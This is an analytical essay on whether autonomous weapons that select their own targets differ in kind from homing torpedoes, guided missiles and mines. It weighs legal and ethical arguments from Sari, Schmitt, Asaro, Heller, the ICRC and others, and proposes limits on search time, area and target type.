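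CAPTOR is a better precedent because it could already attack a submarine that no person had picked out, so supporters don't need a chain of steps to reach autonomous selection. But Work also explains that the risk was so low because there were no civilian objects in the depths where CAPTOR operated, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A precedent is strongest for cases that share the features that made it acceptable, and a drone that searches a road for trucks shares none of these. A supporter could fairly reply that this is an objection to using the drone on a road with traffic, not to autonomous selection. But a supporter who says this gives up the claim that past practice has settled the matter for autonomous weapons in general.

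### The argument from definition

The usual "select and engage" definition seems to support the same conclusion more directly. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and find that both governments and campaign groups use it. They note that it covers many weapons that have existed for decades, including anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines.

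Critics have sometimes used the term "autonomous weapon" just as broadly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), an influential early critique, lists cruise missiles and torpedoes among existing autonomous weapon systems. If that is right, armed forces accepted autonomous weapons decades ago.

Lundgren and Wood do not draw this conclusion. They take no position on which weapons are permissible, and they consider the standard definition too broad. Read literally, it includes combat dogs and even soldiers, who also select and engage targets without further input. It might also include a chatbot that picks out foreign users of a social network and sends them tailored propaganda. Yet it excludes an autonomous weapon that has temporarily broken down, because the weapon cannot select targets. Lundgren and Wood also find the definition of lethal autonomous weapons that emerged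 from the Geneva talks too broad, because it could apply to a system that attacks only equipment if the falling debris might kill someone.

Even if the chatbot and a missile-armed drone belong to the same class, accepting one is no reason to accept the other, so the definition alone cannot establish a precedent. The standard definition also includes landmines, and most states have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. If belonging to the class were enough, mines would support a ban as strongly as interceptors support permission.

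A narrower definition would not settle the question either. Scharre and Horowitz think that any definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what increased autonomy might bring. But Lundgren and Wood object to definitions designed to ensure that autonomous weapons do, or do not, already exist. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

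Lundgren and Wood prefer to keep a broad base definition and add further terms to suit each purpose. Under this approach, anyone comparing an old weapon with a new one has to compare their individual features.

### The argument from consistency

Some critics want a person to choose, or at least approve, each target at the moment of attack. The argument from consistency is that this demand would also apply to weapons that few people want to ban. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of standards proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that seeks limits on military robots. They write that if states applied those standards strictly, states would have to ban huge classes of weapons going back to the catapult.

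Work uses the CBU-105 as an example. Its skeets attack within seconds of release, so a human veto over each shot would require 40 operators, each watching a single skeet. He points out that nobody has imposed that standard even on unguided weapons. A commander who had to meet it might switch to unguided bombs and harm more civilians.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller develops the argument furthest in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which responds to an ethical test that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2018. The test requires a direct link between the intent of the person who starts an attack and the attack's outcome. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon weakens that link because its user does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when.

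Heller answers that soldiers have long attacked without knowing these things. After a sonar contact, a helicopter crew can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which will attack any submarine within range. CAPTOR would attack any Soviet submarine that came close enough. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot at a suspected enemy position to make the enemy move or shoot back. In "barrage fire", they fill an area or a volume of space with fire instead of aiming at a particular target. Heller concludes that autonomous and non-autonomous weapons attack the same kinds of targets, since people can use either against a specific target, a specific group or a general class.

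These examples are effective objections to the ICRC's test, which depends on what the user knows, but less effective against a rule about what determines which object is hit. The helicopter crew has already detected a submarine, much as Fido's crews had. A barrage lands where the gunners aimed it, whoever is there, so the shells don't select targets. Of the four examples, only CAPTOR clearly attacks an object that no human picked.

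A critic can therefore stop demanding detailed knowledge at the moment of attack and ask only that a human choose the specific target or group of targets beforehand. Scharre and Horowitz make this distinction in their definition. It permits the torpedo, the barrage and the CBU-105, but not CAPTOR or a Harpy that chooses which radar to attack.

Heller also argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the human who determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack has decided to kill. The weapon only carries out a rule, such as to fire if a camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95 percent and otherwise to keep searching. This is a good answer to critics who write as if the machine made a moral decision. But choosing a category of targets is not the same as choosing a particular target within it, and Heller himself accepts that the user cannot know every target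 in advance.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, looks for human control at an earlier stage. Much of the human choice in NATO's six-phase targeting cycle comes well before launch, because people analyse, check and rank targets before they decide which weapon to use. This supports the continuity view if the resulting list names a particular bridge or radar, but less so if it names only a type of target.

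If an old weapon and a new one are alike in every relevant way, consistency requires only that people judge them alike, and they could judge both to be wrong. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, compares an autonomous weapon with a cruise missile and a landmine. An officer who launches a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who will die. A mine kills whoever triggers it, so its victim is undetermined when soldiers lay it. If soldiers can use these weapons and still respect the humanity of their enemies, Sparrow sees no reason why uncertainty about the victim should make this impossible with an autonomous weapon. But he adds that many people are already uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and that the comparison might make them more uneasy.

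The reverse argument is more plausible for some weapons than for others. Someone who already objects to landmines gives up little by treating autonomous weapons the same way, but someone who objects to every attack on an unseen person would also have to reject most artillery, which few critics are willing to do. Supporters therefore have a strong argument when they say that a general objection to distance or uncertainty would rule out weapons that most critics accept. Their argument is weaker when they infer from long use that a weapon is acceptable, because armies also used anti-personnel mines for a long time before most states renounced them.

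Some philosophers have changed their approach in response to this problem. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call his distinction between autonomous and widely accepted weapons "illusory". They later looked for a different distinction with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020). There, the three acknowledge that if the worries about autonomous weapons apply equally to long-range weapons, the acceptance of long-range weapons seems to be a reason to accept autonomous ones.

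They suggest that the difference lies in what soldiers agree to when they take up arms. On their account, soldiers give up the right not to be targeted only to other humans, who can understand the value of a life, and a human combatant cannot pass this privilege on to a machine. That would explain why a soldier might accept the risk of a cruise missile but not of an autonomous weapon. But the argument works only if the machine itself does the targeting and is not just a person's means of doing it, and Heller disputes this.

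### The argument from law

Supporters can also argue from what states have agreed to rather than from ethics. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, finds no legal requirement for human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. He writes that the states in the Geneva talks had not acknowledged such a requirement, and that their views varied too widely to support the claim that a prohibition existed.

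Jensen also draws on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article sets out the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take to protect civilians. Jensen reads it as requiring an analysis, but not requiring that a human perform it. Because a machine might one day do the analysis as well as a person or better, he argues that the law should demand the "best application possible", whether or not a human provides it.

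Jensen also quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. Ney regarded human control as a useful means of following the law rather than an end in itself. His remark about manual operation does little to support autonomous selection, because a critic can readily accept it and still insist that a person choose the target of a missile that flies itself.

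Work also supports continuity but reads the law more cautiously than Jensen, leaving the legal analysis to people. One of Work's principles is that the law does not allow weapons to make legal determinations, because only people must comply with it and answer for their decisions. Another is that whoever authorises an attack needs enough information about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Work thinks a person can meet these duties before activating an autonomous weapon. However, this position makes a long search harder to justify, because a commander's information about the surroundings goes out of date while the weapon is in the air.

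The lack of consensus among states prevents supporters from claiming that autonomous target selection is accepted, just as it prevents critics from claiming an agreed prohibition. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany believe the law requires a degree of human control in selecting and engaging targets. Work concedes that the law of war neither specifically prohibits the use of autonomy in weapons nor expressly approves it. Without a ban, a state may be free to use an autonomous weapon that complies with the rest of the law, but that freedom comes from the absence of a rule and does not depend on the earlier use of weapons such as homing torpedoes.

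Long practice by some states also does not show that all states agree. Work's eight-decade history covers American weapons. In a 2015 survey, Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing human-supervised defences, but they found only one operational loitering munition that selected its own targets, Harpy. Other states' failure to object to homing torpedoes is weak evidence that they accept autonomous selection, because the crews who fired the torpedoes had usually found a ship or submarine to attack. To treat that silence as consent, a supporter would have to show that those states regarded the two practices as the same.

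## The view that choosing the particular target is a difference in kind

Many lawyers and philosophers consider firing a homing torpedo a different practice from sending out a weapon to find its own target. A torpedo crew chooses the ship it fires at, even though the explosion comes later. When a crew launches a weapon to attack any ship of a certain type, somebody has chosen the type, but nobody has chosen the ship that sinks. On this view the length of the delay does not matter, so a weapon that flies for two hours to a chosen bridge differs in kind from one that spends ten seconds searching for any vehicle that looks like a tank.

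The claim can be about how to classify weapons, what the law requires before an attack, or what people owe to those they kill. Someone can accept one version and reject the others.

### Two classes of weapon

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) defends autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He is replying to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a ban. Schmitt rejects the ban but thinks the group was right to leave fire-and-forget missiles out of it, because semi-autonomous weapons "differ qualitatively" from fully autonomous ones.

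In Schmitt's view, this difference does not make autonomous weapons unlawful. Armed forces could lawfully use even a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians where there are no civilians for it to hit, such as against tanks in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from any shipping route. A commander who sent the same weapon into a town would commit a war crime.

Schmitt's wording, however, draws the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons in an odd place. He describes semi-autonomous weapons as attacking specific targets "or categories of targets" that a human operator selects. By that description Harpy is semi-autonomous, because its crew selects categories of radar. Yet he also expects fully autonomous weapons to attack only what meets criteria that people have set in advance, which is nearly the same thing. This may explain why he wrote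 that no fully autonomous weapon had left the drawing board. Saxon notes that in the same year the UN investigator Christof Heyns named Harpy as a robotic weapon already in use. Saying that a human "selected" the target does not separate the two classes unless it is clear whether the human selected a particular target or a category of targets.

### What a person can verify before launch

Sari finds a reason for insisting on the thing itself in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, under which attackers must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. Sari divides this duty into four tasks:

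- **Information gathering:** finding out about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation:** determining whether the law allows an attack on it.
- **Individuation:** confirming that the object just assessed is the object that the force will strike.

Suppose a military staff wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a wood. Analysts study drone footage, check it against another source and conclude that the vehicle is a military objective. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the vehicle in its sights is the one in the file. People have done all four tasks before launch.

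Now suppose that the order is to destroy any rocket launcher in the valley. People can still make the legal characterisation, since rocket launchers are military objectives by their nature, and they can set how closely a vehicle must match the profile. But they cannot confirm anything about the vehicle the weapon will strike, because no one has found it yet. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari points out that knowing it is lawful to attack launchers does not establish whether the object on a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The weapon has to do the individuation itself, once it detects something.

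More careful preparation would not remove this problem. If analysts located every launcher in the valley, the crew could send a weapon against each one, but then people, rather than the weapons, would be selecting the targets.

Sari's reading of the duty as one about particular objects has good support. A 1958 Red Cross draft separately required that a target belong to a category of recognised military importance and that the attacker duly identify it. Norway's military manual says that a planned attack on a person involves locating "the right person". Under NATO procedure, headquarters may approve a target from a file days or weeks before the strike, so the crew must still identify the actual object immediately before engaging it.

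People who agree that the particular target has not been chosen at launch can still disagree about whether a machine may choose it. Sari thinks it may. He reads Article 57 as binding the people who plan an attack but letting them use a machine to carry out the duty, provided that it meets the standard that applies to them. The Red Cross disagrees, and wants people to complete every legal judgment by the time they activate the weapon. Sari also cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who go much further and hold that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires.

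### A person for each killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues for a duty never to let an automated process begin the use of lethal force unless a human has judged that use morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He calls autonomous weapons a qualitative shift because they remove human judgement from the decision to begin using lethal force. His objection does not cover the guided bombs and missiles on a remotely piloted drone, since people still control every decision to target and fire.

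Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also objects that a machine would determine where, when and against what force is applied. It argues that this would offend human dignity, because the machine cannot understand the value of a life and its algorithms reduce the people it targets to data points. The news site Common Dreams quotes the group as saying that this concern would remain even if the weapons never made an error. A better sensor would therefore answer the worry about the ice-cream van but not the moral objection. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a submission to the UN secretary-general, quotes Heyns on what would be missing: "a sufficient level of deliberate human choice about the matter".

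Campaigners sometimes understate the human role in choosing targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) says that no person takes part in deciding who or what force will be used against. But people choose the target profile and usually the area, which rules out most people and objects. Heyns (2017) is more exact in saying that on-board computers determine against whom to direct force and when to release it, while humans remain in the wider decision-making loop.

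Asaro's phrase "each and every case" is also ambiguous. If it means each person killed, most artillery fails the requirement, because a gun crew rarely knows who is inside the building it shells. If it means each use of force, the gun crew meets the requirement, but Harpy's crew can say that it does too, because it judged the launch. The disagreement is then about when the use of force begins. Sari reports that lawyers have not settled whether an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when the system is activated, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects one.

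There is some reason to favor the later moments. A shell will come down somewhere, so whoever fires it has begun to use force, but a loitering weapon may circle for hours, find no radar and attack nothing. Launching it is more like permitting an attack than making one, and permission for an unspecified attack falls well short of the considered decision Asaro has in mind.

Asaro concedes that some existing weapons and practices arguably involve no direct human decision to kill. He does not regard them as precedents to follow, and wants states to adopt the rule before more such systems appear. He is proposing a rule and does not claim that armed forces have always kept it, so past practice is poor evidence against him. For the same reason, he cannot use the older weapons as proof that states already accept the rule.

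### Six orders to a weapon

The following orders leave progressively more for the weapon to settle.

| Order | What people settle before launch | What the weapon settles |
|---|---|---|
| Hit this bridge | The object | At most, the exact point of impact |
| Hit the ship we have tracked until now | The ship, with a forecast of its position | Which radar echo to follow |
| Hit a ship in this convoy | The group | Which member of the group |
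| Hit any warship of this class in this box of sea | The class and the box | Whether a ship belongs to the class, and which one to hit |
| Hit any hostile radar that transmits in the next six hours | The types of radar, the area and the period | Whether a signal matches, and which radar to hit |
| Hit any person who matches this profile | The profile, the area and the period | Whether a person matches, and whom to hit |

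In the bridge case, people have settled everything. A crew that tracks a ship until launch can also complete the four tasks of verification, but its individuation of the ship is partly a forecast. If the seeker locks on only near the end of the flight, the crew has to rely on it to lock on to the same ship. Sari quotes a 2025 US paper which says that operators "generally" fire such weapons when they anticipate that this will happen. Even if the forecast is wrong, the crew meant a particular ship, and a missile that sinks another warship of the same class has hit the wrong one.

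In the convoy example, the crew chooses the group and the seeker determines which ship the missile hits. US policy counts this as human selection because the group is specific. The best justification is that a person can check every member of a known group before firing. If the crew has identified all twelve ships in a convoy as enemy warships, the missile will hit a verified target whichever ship it follows. If one of the twelve is a hospital ship, its safety depends on the seeker, not on the crew's choice of group.

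An order to hit any warship of a class is different because the crew may not know which ships are in the target area, and could learn only from news reports which one it attacked. Any ship of that class is an acceptable target, so the weapon cannot hit the wrong one within the class.

Harpy, which attacks hostile radars, raises the same issue for longer, but Sari considers the machine's share of the work modest. The signal Harpy matches is what identifies the object as a hostile radar, so the match needs little interpretation. Harpy also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of a chosen target. The CAPTOR mine is a similar case. Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from mines because a typical mine applies no criteria and merely reacts to whatever sets it off, but CAPTOR ignored surface ships and waited for a submarine.

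A matching signal still doesn't show what surrounds the antenna. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to Sari, nobody can weigh the two without knowing the nature, location and surroundings of the actual target, so people cannot finish this judgment before the weapon has found one. Schmitt suggests that people could instead set a cautious maximum of civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank. The weapon would then estimate the harm around the tank it found and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that maximum.

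A preset limit on harm would account for the harm better than for the military advantage. Schmitt himself points out that destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. He proposes letting people adjust the limit as the fighting develops and letting the weapon refine it, for instance by allowing more harm when it detects a concentration of tanks. Each refinement gives the weapon a larger part in the judgment. In its submission, Human Rights Watch calls recent attempts to build such thresholds into automated systems inadequate.

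With people, even the match is hard to interpret. A radar's transmissions identify it, but a warm, upright shape with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer. A surrendering soldier may have the same shape and temperature as one who is fighting. Schmitt expects that sensors could learn to recognise a child or a carried weapon and adjust the probability accordingly, but he grants that it would be very hard to program the right level of doubt for each situation.

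Some who make the moral argument draw their firmest line just before this last order. Human Rights Watch wants states to prohibit weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2018), in *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that attack only equipment, but not in lethal ones. The legal argument draws the line earlier, at the order to hit any warship of a class. The two arguments differ here because equipment often has people in it. A weapon whose target profile describes only a warship's hull may still kill two hundred sailors whom no one picked out.

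### When the seeker picks among similar ships

Gubrud (2015) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the official distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons obscures the fact that some weapons classed as semi-autonomous select their own targets. His main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon then entering production, which the Pentagon classified as semi-autonomous. A video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile flying around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and identifying the one ship it would attack among others nearby, all without contact with a human.

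The label had practical consequences, because the US directive of 2012 required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its fielding, but exempted semi-autonomous weapons. The directive defined target selection only as the determination that a target or specific group "is to be engaged". Gubrud asks how a person has to specify that target, which might be by name, type, location or a description of its behaviour. He remarks that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the robot assassin of the *Terminator* films might qualify as semi-autonomous.

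Gubrud's deeper point is that the missile can aim only at what its sensors register, whatever target the crew intended. At the end of its flight, it approaches a ship it has never detected before. Its sensors collect radar echoes and infrared light, which vary with the angle, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computer compares the readings with a database and produces a score. The threshold for attack must be lower than complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud would therefore call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention. In his view, this includes a missile that hits the intended ship, since the hit shows only that the missile has not malfunctioned yet.

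He is right that the seeker works the same way whether the order names one ship or a class of ships. But people also aim at what they perceive, and they also get it wrong. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Despite the error, it was still clear what the pilots were supposed to attack. Likewise, an order that only one ship can satisfy still differs from one that any of twenty ships would satisfy, even when the seeker's match is uncertain.

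Gubrud's objection does confirm that the difference lies in the crew's order and knowledge, not in the missile. Sari accepts this in a footnote, writing that a lock-on-after-launch missile shades into a weapon that selects its own target if the crew widens its release settings so that the seeker may take any member of a class within a search area. A similar change is possible with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. If the bomb cannot find it, Rafael leaves it to the user's own rules whether the bomb may attack something else. By changing that rule, an air force could make the bomb select its own target without altering its sensor.

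Gubrud's own proposals also rely on a version of the distinction he attacks, between a particular target and a category of targets. He would exclude missiles that fly to coordinates from a new treaty and allow supervised defences against incoming munitions, but he would never permit autonomous systems to seek "generic target classes". That rule would have little basis if his objection made the distinction worthless. He objects mainly to the term "semi-autonomous", which he thinks lets officials treat a missile that searches for its target as an ordinary one.

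### People whom nobody chose

Another objection is that artillery can kill people the gunners never chose. A shell aimed at a command post may kill a cook, a visitor and a family next door. If it is acceptable for people to die without anyone having chosen them, it is hard to see why somebody must choose the particular object that is hit.

One can answer this from the law, which treats the target and the bystanders differently. The gunners can weigh the expected deaths next door against the value of destroying a particular command post. They may judge badly or have old information, but they know what the attack is for and where it will land. If the order is to hit any radar, nobody can make this judgment about the actual site before launch.

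Courts have also expected those who fire artillery to identify a specific target. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general. According to Sari, the judges looked for credible intelligence about a specific target, found none, and did not accept as a defence the bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones in which they took place. An artillery commander who fires at a district because it probably contains something military therefore breaks the law. Such shelling is the closest artillery comes to an order to attack a category of target rather than a particular one, and because it is illegal, it is a poor precedent for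 autonomous target selection.

The legal answer may not satisfy someone who cares about the people killed rather than legal procedure. The family next door and the radar's crew are equally dead, and nobody considered them individually in either case. The moral argument has to rest on a difference in how they were killed. One difference is that a shell kills whoever is near it, whatever they look like, while a person targeted by a profile weapon dies because they resemble the profile. Somebody decided in advance what heat, shape or movement would count as a match, and nobody asked whether it meant the same thing in this person's case. This difference is real and explains why the phrase "data points" fits the profile weapon better than the shell.

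It is less clear that selecting people by profile makes their deaths worse. A weapon that uses a profile also spares people who do not match it, which a shell never does. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) says that the debate typically either exaggerates or downplays how new this violence is. It still holds that autonomous weapons dehumanise people, including those who use them, because the technology makes killing more routine and so erodes moral restraint. The concern about users does not depend on whether being killed by such a weapon is a greater wrong than being killed by a shell, but armies could make killing routine with artillery too.

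### How sharp the line is

Whether a person has chosen the target depends on whether somebody could have listed, before launch, each thing the weapon was meant to hit. For a bridge or a tracked ship, that list has one entry. Nobody could list the particular radar that may start transmitting five hours later, or the particular person who may walk into the area. The distinction between these cases is as sharp as most in the law of war, but it is less clear for a weapon fired at a convoy or into a defined area of sea.

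Firing at the convoy is still a human choice of target as long as the crew knows what is in it. But at night, with merchant ships joining and leaving, "this convoy" may mean little more than "whatever ships are there". Conversely, if a navy has watched the box of sea all day and knows that it contains exactly two frigates of the class, an order to hit any frigate of that class amounts to an order to hit those two.

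How long such knowledge stays accurate depends on how fast ships can enter the area. Take a square box with sides of 40 nautical miles and ships that can steam at 30 knots. If the missile's flight and search last half an hour, any ship within 15 nautical miles of the box could enter it in time. To be sure which ships the missile could encounter, the navy would have to know of every relevant ship in the box and in a 15-mile border around it, an area of about 4,700 square nautical miles. If the weapon searches for six hours, the border grows to 180 nautical miles and the area to about 132,000 square nautical miles, roughly the size of Sweden. A navy might be able to monitor the smaller area with a few patrol aircraft. In the larger one, an order to attack two known frigates will probably have become an order to attack a category of ship before the weapon runs out of fuel.

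A weapon sent to find one named person would blur the distinction in another way. Schmitt thinks software able to recognise individuals for such strikes is likely to appear. A human would have chosen the target by name but might not know where that person was, and the weapon would have to identify the right face in a crowd. Asaro could object that no one had judged the killing in its actual circumstances, including who was standing beside the target at the time.

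## The view that limits on time, area and target type matter most

If a weapon searches for long enough, an order to attack two known frigates becomes an order to attack any frigate of their class. Some people conclude that a weapon's search time, search area and permitted target types, all of which a commander can limit, matter more than whether the weapon selects its own targets. Longer searches, larger areas and broader target types increase the risk to bystanders whether autonomous selection differs from a torpedo's homing in kind or only in degree, so on this view that question doesn't have to be settled first.

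### What a user must know at activation

The ICRC gives a detailed legal version of this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that first appeared in October 2025. The ICRC writes that autonomous weapons create compliance problems that "do not exist, or do not exist to the same degree" when the user chooses the target, time and place, but it does not say whether the difference is one of kind.

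The ICRC starts from the premise that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, their last chance to do so is when they activate it, so the ICRC treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation. It cites the 1996 rules on mines, which apply several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

The user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the assigned area and at any time while the weapon is active. This standard is demanding if there may be many strikes. For example, if each strike independently has a 99 percent chance of being lawful, the chance that all of them are lawful is 95 percent for five strikes and 67 percent for 40, the number of skeets in one CBU-105.

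According to the ICRC, people can make such a judgment only under strict constraints. It wants a treaty to limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates and how many times it may strike, and to confine it to places without civilians or civilian objects. Where feasible, a person should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself.

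The ICRC would also restrict these weapons to what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, because the user's judgment must still be correct when the weapon strikes. A warship that is a military objective today will probably still be one tomorrow, so its status is unlikely to change during an hour's search. But a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians in the afternoon, and a soldier can surrender or collapse from wounds within seconds.

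This helps to explain why the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people rather than just limit how long they can search. It would also ban weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. In August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to add the ban on targeting people to the Geneva text and to restore a provision from earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

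The ICRC counts mines, sensor-fuzed munitions, some loitering munitions and ships' close-in guns as autonomous weapons already in use. But it observes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Sensor-fuzed munitions are an exception on the last point, because nobody can intervene once their submunitions are falling. Armies used mines much less restrictively, with results that the ICRC calls unacceptable. On this reading, long practice supports use within similar limits, but it is poor evidence for allowing a weapon that searches for trucks near a town.

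### Two other ways to set the limits

Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, arrives at similar limits by examining how a weapon applies force. Its *Target profiles* (2020) calls the process "sensor-analysis-force". The group's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* explains that the processing of sensor data after the last human decision determines exactly what the weapon strikes, when and where. This description avoids the dispute over whether a machine can decide anything. It also covers both old and new weapons, since a skeet, a CAPTOR mine and Harpy all apply force in this way.

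Within this broad class, Moyes (2019) proposes two bans in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a policy note for the group. One covers weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets, and the other covers weapons so complex that nobody can meaningfully control them. For the rest, Article 36 (2024) would require users to understand what could trigger the weapon, assess the place where they intend to use it, and limit how long and over what area it operates enough that they can meaningfully apply existing law.

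The organisation also notes that limiting target types can reduce the number of unintended objects that fit the target profile, such as civilian vehicles that look like military ones. It welcomes self-destruct mechanisms but warns that they are not a solution on their own. A weapon with a one-hour timer could still strike a bus before the timer runs out.

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, turns limits of this sort into a test that lawyers could apply when they review a new weapon. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, calls autonomous weapons a "fundamental departure" from all earlier ones, so he does not deny a difference in kind. But he thinks that "meaningful human control", a standard with wide international support, is useless until someone says what it means in practice. His test has three factors:

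- **Time:** the longest possible interval between the moment a person can no longer abort or divert the weapon and its last possible strike.
- **Geography:** the size of the area in which the weapon may strike, and what sort of place it is.
- **Discernment:** how well the weapon distinguishes its proper target from other things, and whether it must do so before striking.

Cook applies the test to three systems, including the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, and the ACTUV, which was a planned uncrewed vessel for hunting submarines.

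| System | Time | Geography | Discernment | Cook's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet for each mine, but often large minefields | Very low | Likely to fail, unless soldiers lay it where there are no civilians and remove it in time |
| AMRAAM | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | High | Scores much higher than the mine |
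| ACTUV | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably narrow | Between the other two |

He suggests that the ACTUV's users could improve its score by making it check in regularly with an operator, reducing its patrol area or narrowing the description of its targets. These changes in how people use the vessel would not require a different one.

Cook lets a high score on one factor make up for low scores on the others, whereas the ICRC wants its limits applied in combination. Under Cook's test, a weapon with an excellent sensor might be allowed to roam widely for days. The ICRC would still want it confined to a place without civilians. Cook's approach is more flexible, but it depends heavily on the discernment score, the hardest of the three to measure before a war. An enemy will try to deceive the sensor, but deception cannot enlarge an area correctly programmed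 into the weapon.

### Seconds over a field and hours over a valley

The precedents differ greatly in time and area. One CBU-105 is most effective against vehicles within an area of about 0.07 square kilometres. Its skeets strike within seconds, so ten seconds is a reasonable assumption for the search. Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours, according to both Cook and Sari. The maker says only that it covers a "wide area", so this comparison assumes that the crew assigns it 400 square kilometres, a square with sides of 20 kilometres. The table also includes, for comparison, a single anti-personnel mine that reacts to footsteps within one square metre and stays in the ground for thirty years.

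| Weapon | Area | Time | Area × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU-105 | 0.07 km² | 10 seconds (assumed) | 0.0002 km²-hours |
| One anti-personnel mine | 1 m² (assumed) | 30 years (assumed) | 0.26 km²-hours |
| Harpy | 400 km² (assumed) | 2.5 hours | 1,000 km²-hours |

Harpy's search area is some 5,700 times as large as the CBU-105's and its search lasts 900 times as long, so its product of area and time is about five million times as large. Harpy's product would remain far larger even if the assumptions were substantially wrong. If the skeets searched for 30 seconds and Harpy's crew confined it to 100 square kilometres, the ratio would still be more than 400,000.

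Mines show that the product of area and time does not measure harm. Over thirty years, one mine has about a four-thousandth of the product of a single Harpy flight. Cook writes that Soviet forces laid more than 600,000 mines in Afghanistan, and that these have killed over 23,000 people since 1979. If all the mines had stayed in place for thirty years, their combined product would equal that of only about 160 Harpy flights. They killed so many because people walked where they were laid and because a mine reacts the same way to a child as to a soldier.

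A formula can include both of these factors. Let A be the search area and T the search time. Let d be the number of civilian objects of some type in each square kilometre at the start, and r the number that appear in each square kilometre every hour. If the weapon mistakes a fraction p of them for targets, the expected number of mistaken matches is

M = pA(d + rT).

The product of area and time appears only in the term for new arrivals, prAT. The term for objects present from the start depends on area but not on time, and p and d can outweigh all the other factors.

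If a CBU-105 falls on farmland with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, its footprint contains 1.4 vehicles on average. If its skeets mistake one vehicle in a hundred for an armoured one, M is 0.014, or about one mistake in 70 attacks. If Harpy's 400 square kilometres contain four civilian radars, one more starts up during the search, and Harpy confuses one civilian signal in 10,000 with a hostile one, M is 0.0005, or one mistake in 2,000 flights. These inputs are invented, but they show that Harpy could make fewer mistakes even though its product is five million times larger.

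If a loitering weapon searched for vehicles over 400 square kilometres of the same farmland with the skeets' error rate, the area would contain 8,000 civilian vehicles, and 80 of them would mistakenly match its target profile. A weapon with one warhead can hit only one of the 80, but a swarm could hit them all, which is why the ICRC wants to limit the number of strikes as well as the time and area. A large search area is tolerable only if almost nothing civilian fits the target profile or almost nothing civilian is in the area.

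The product is zero for a shell or a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. Because it applies only to weapons that select targets, it cannot replace the distinction between weapons that select and weapons that do not. Cook's time factor applies to both kinds. By that factor, a Tomahawk without a communications link would score worse than an air-to-air missile, although people chose the exact point where the Tomahawk would land.

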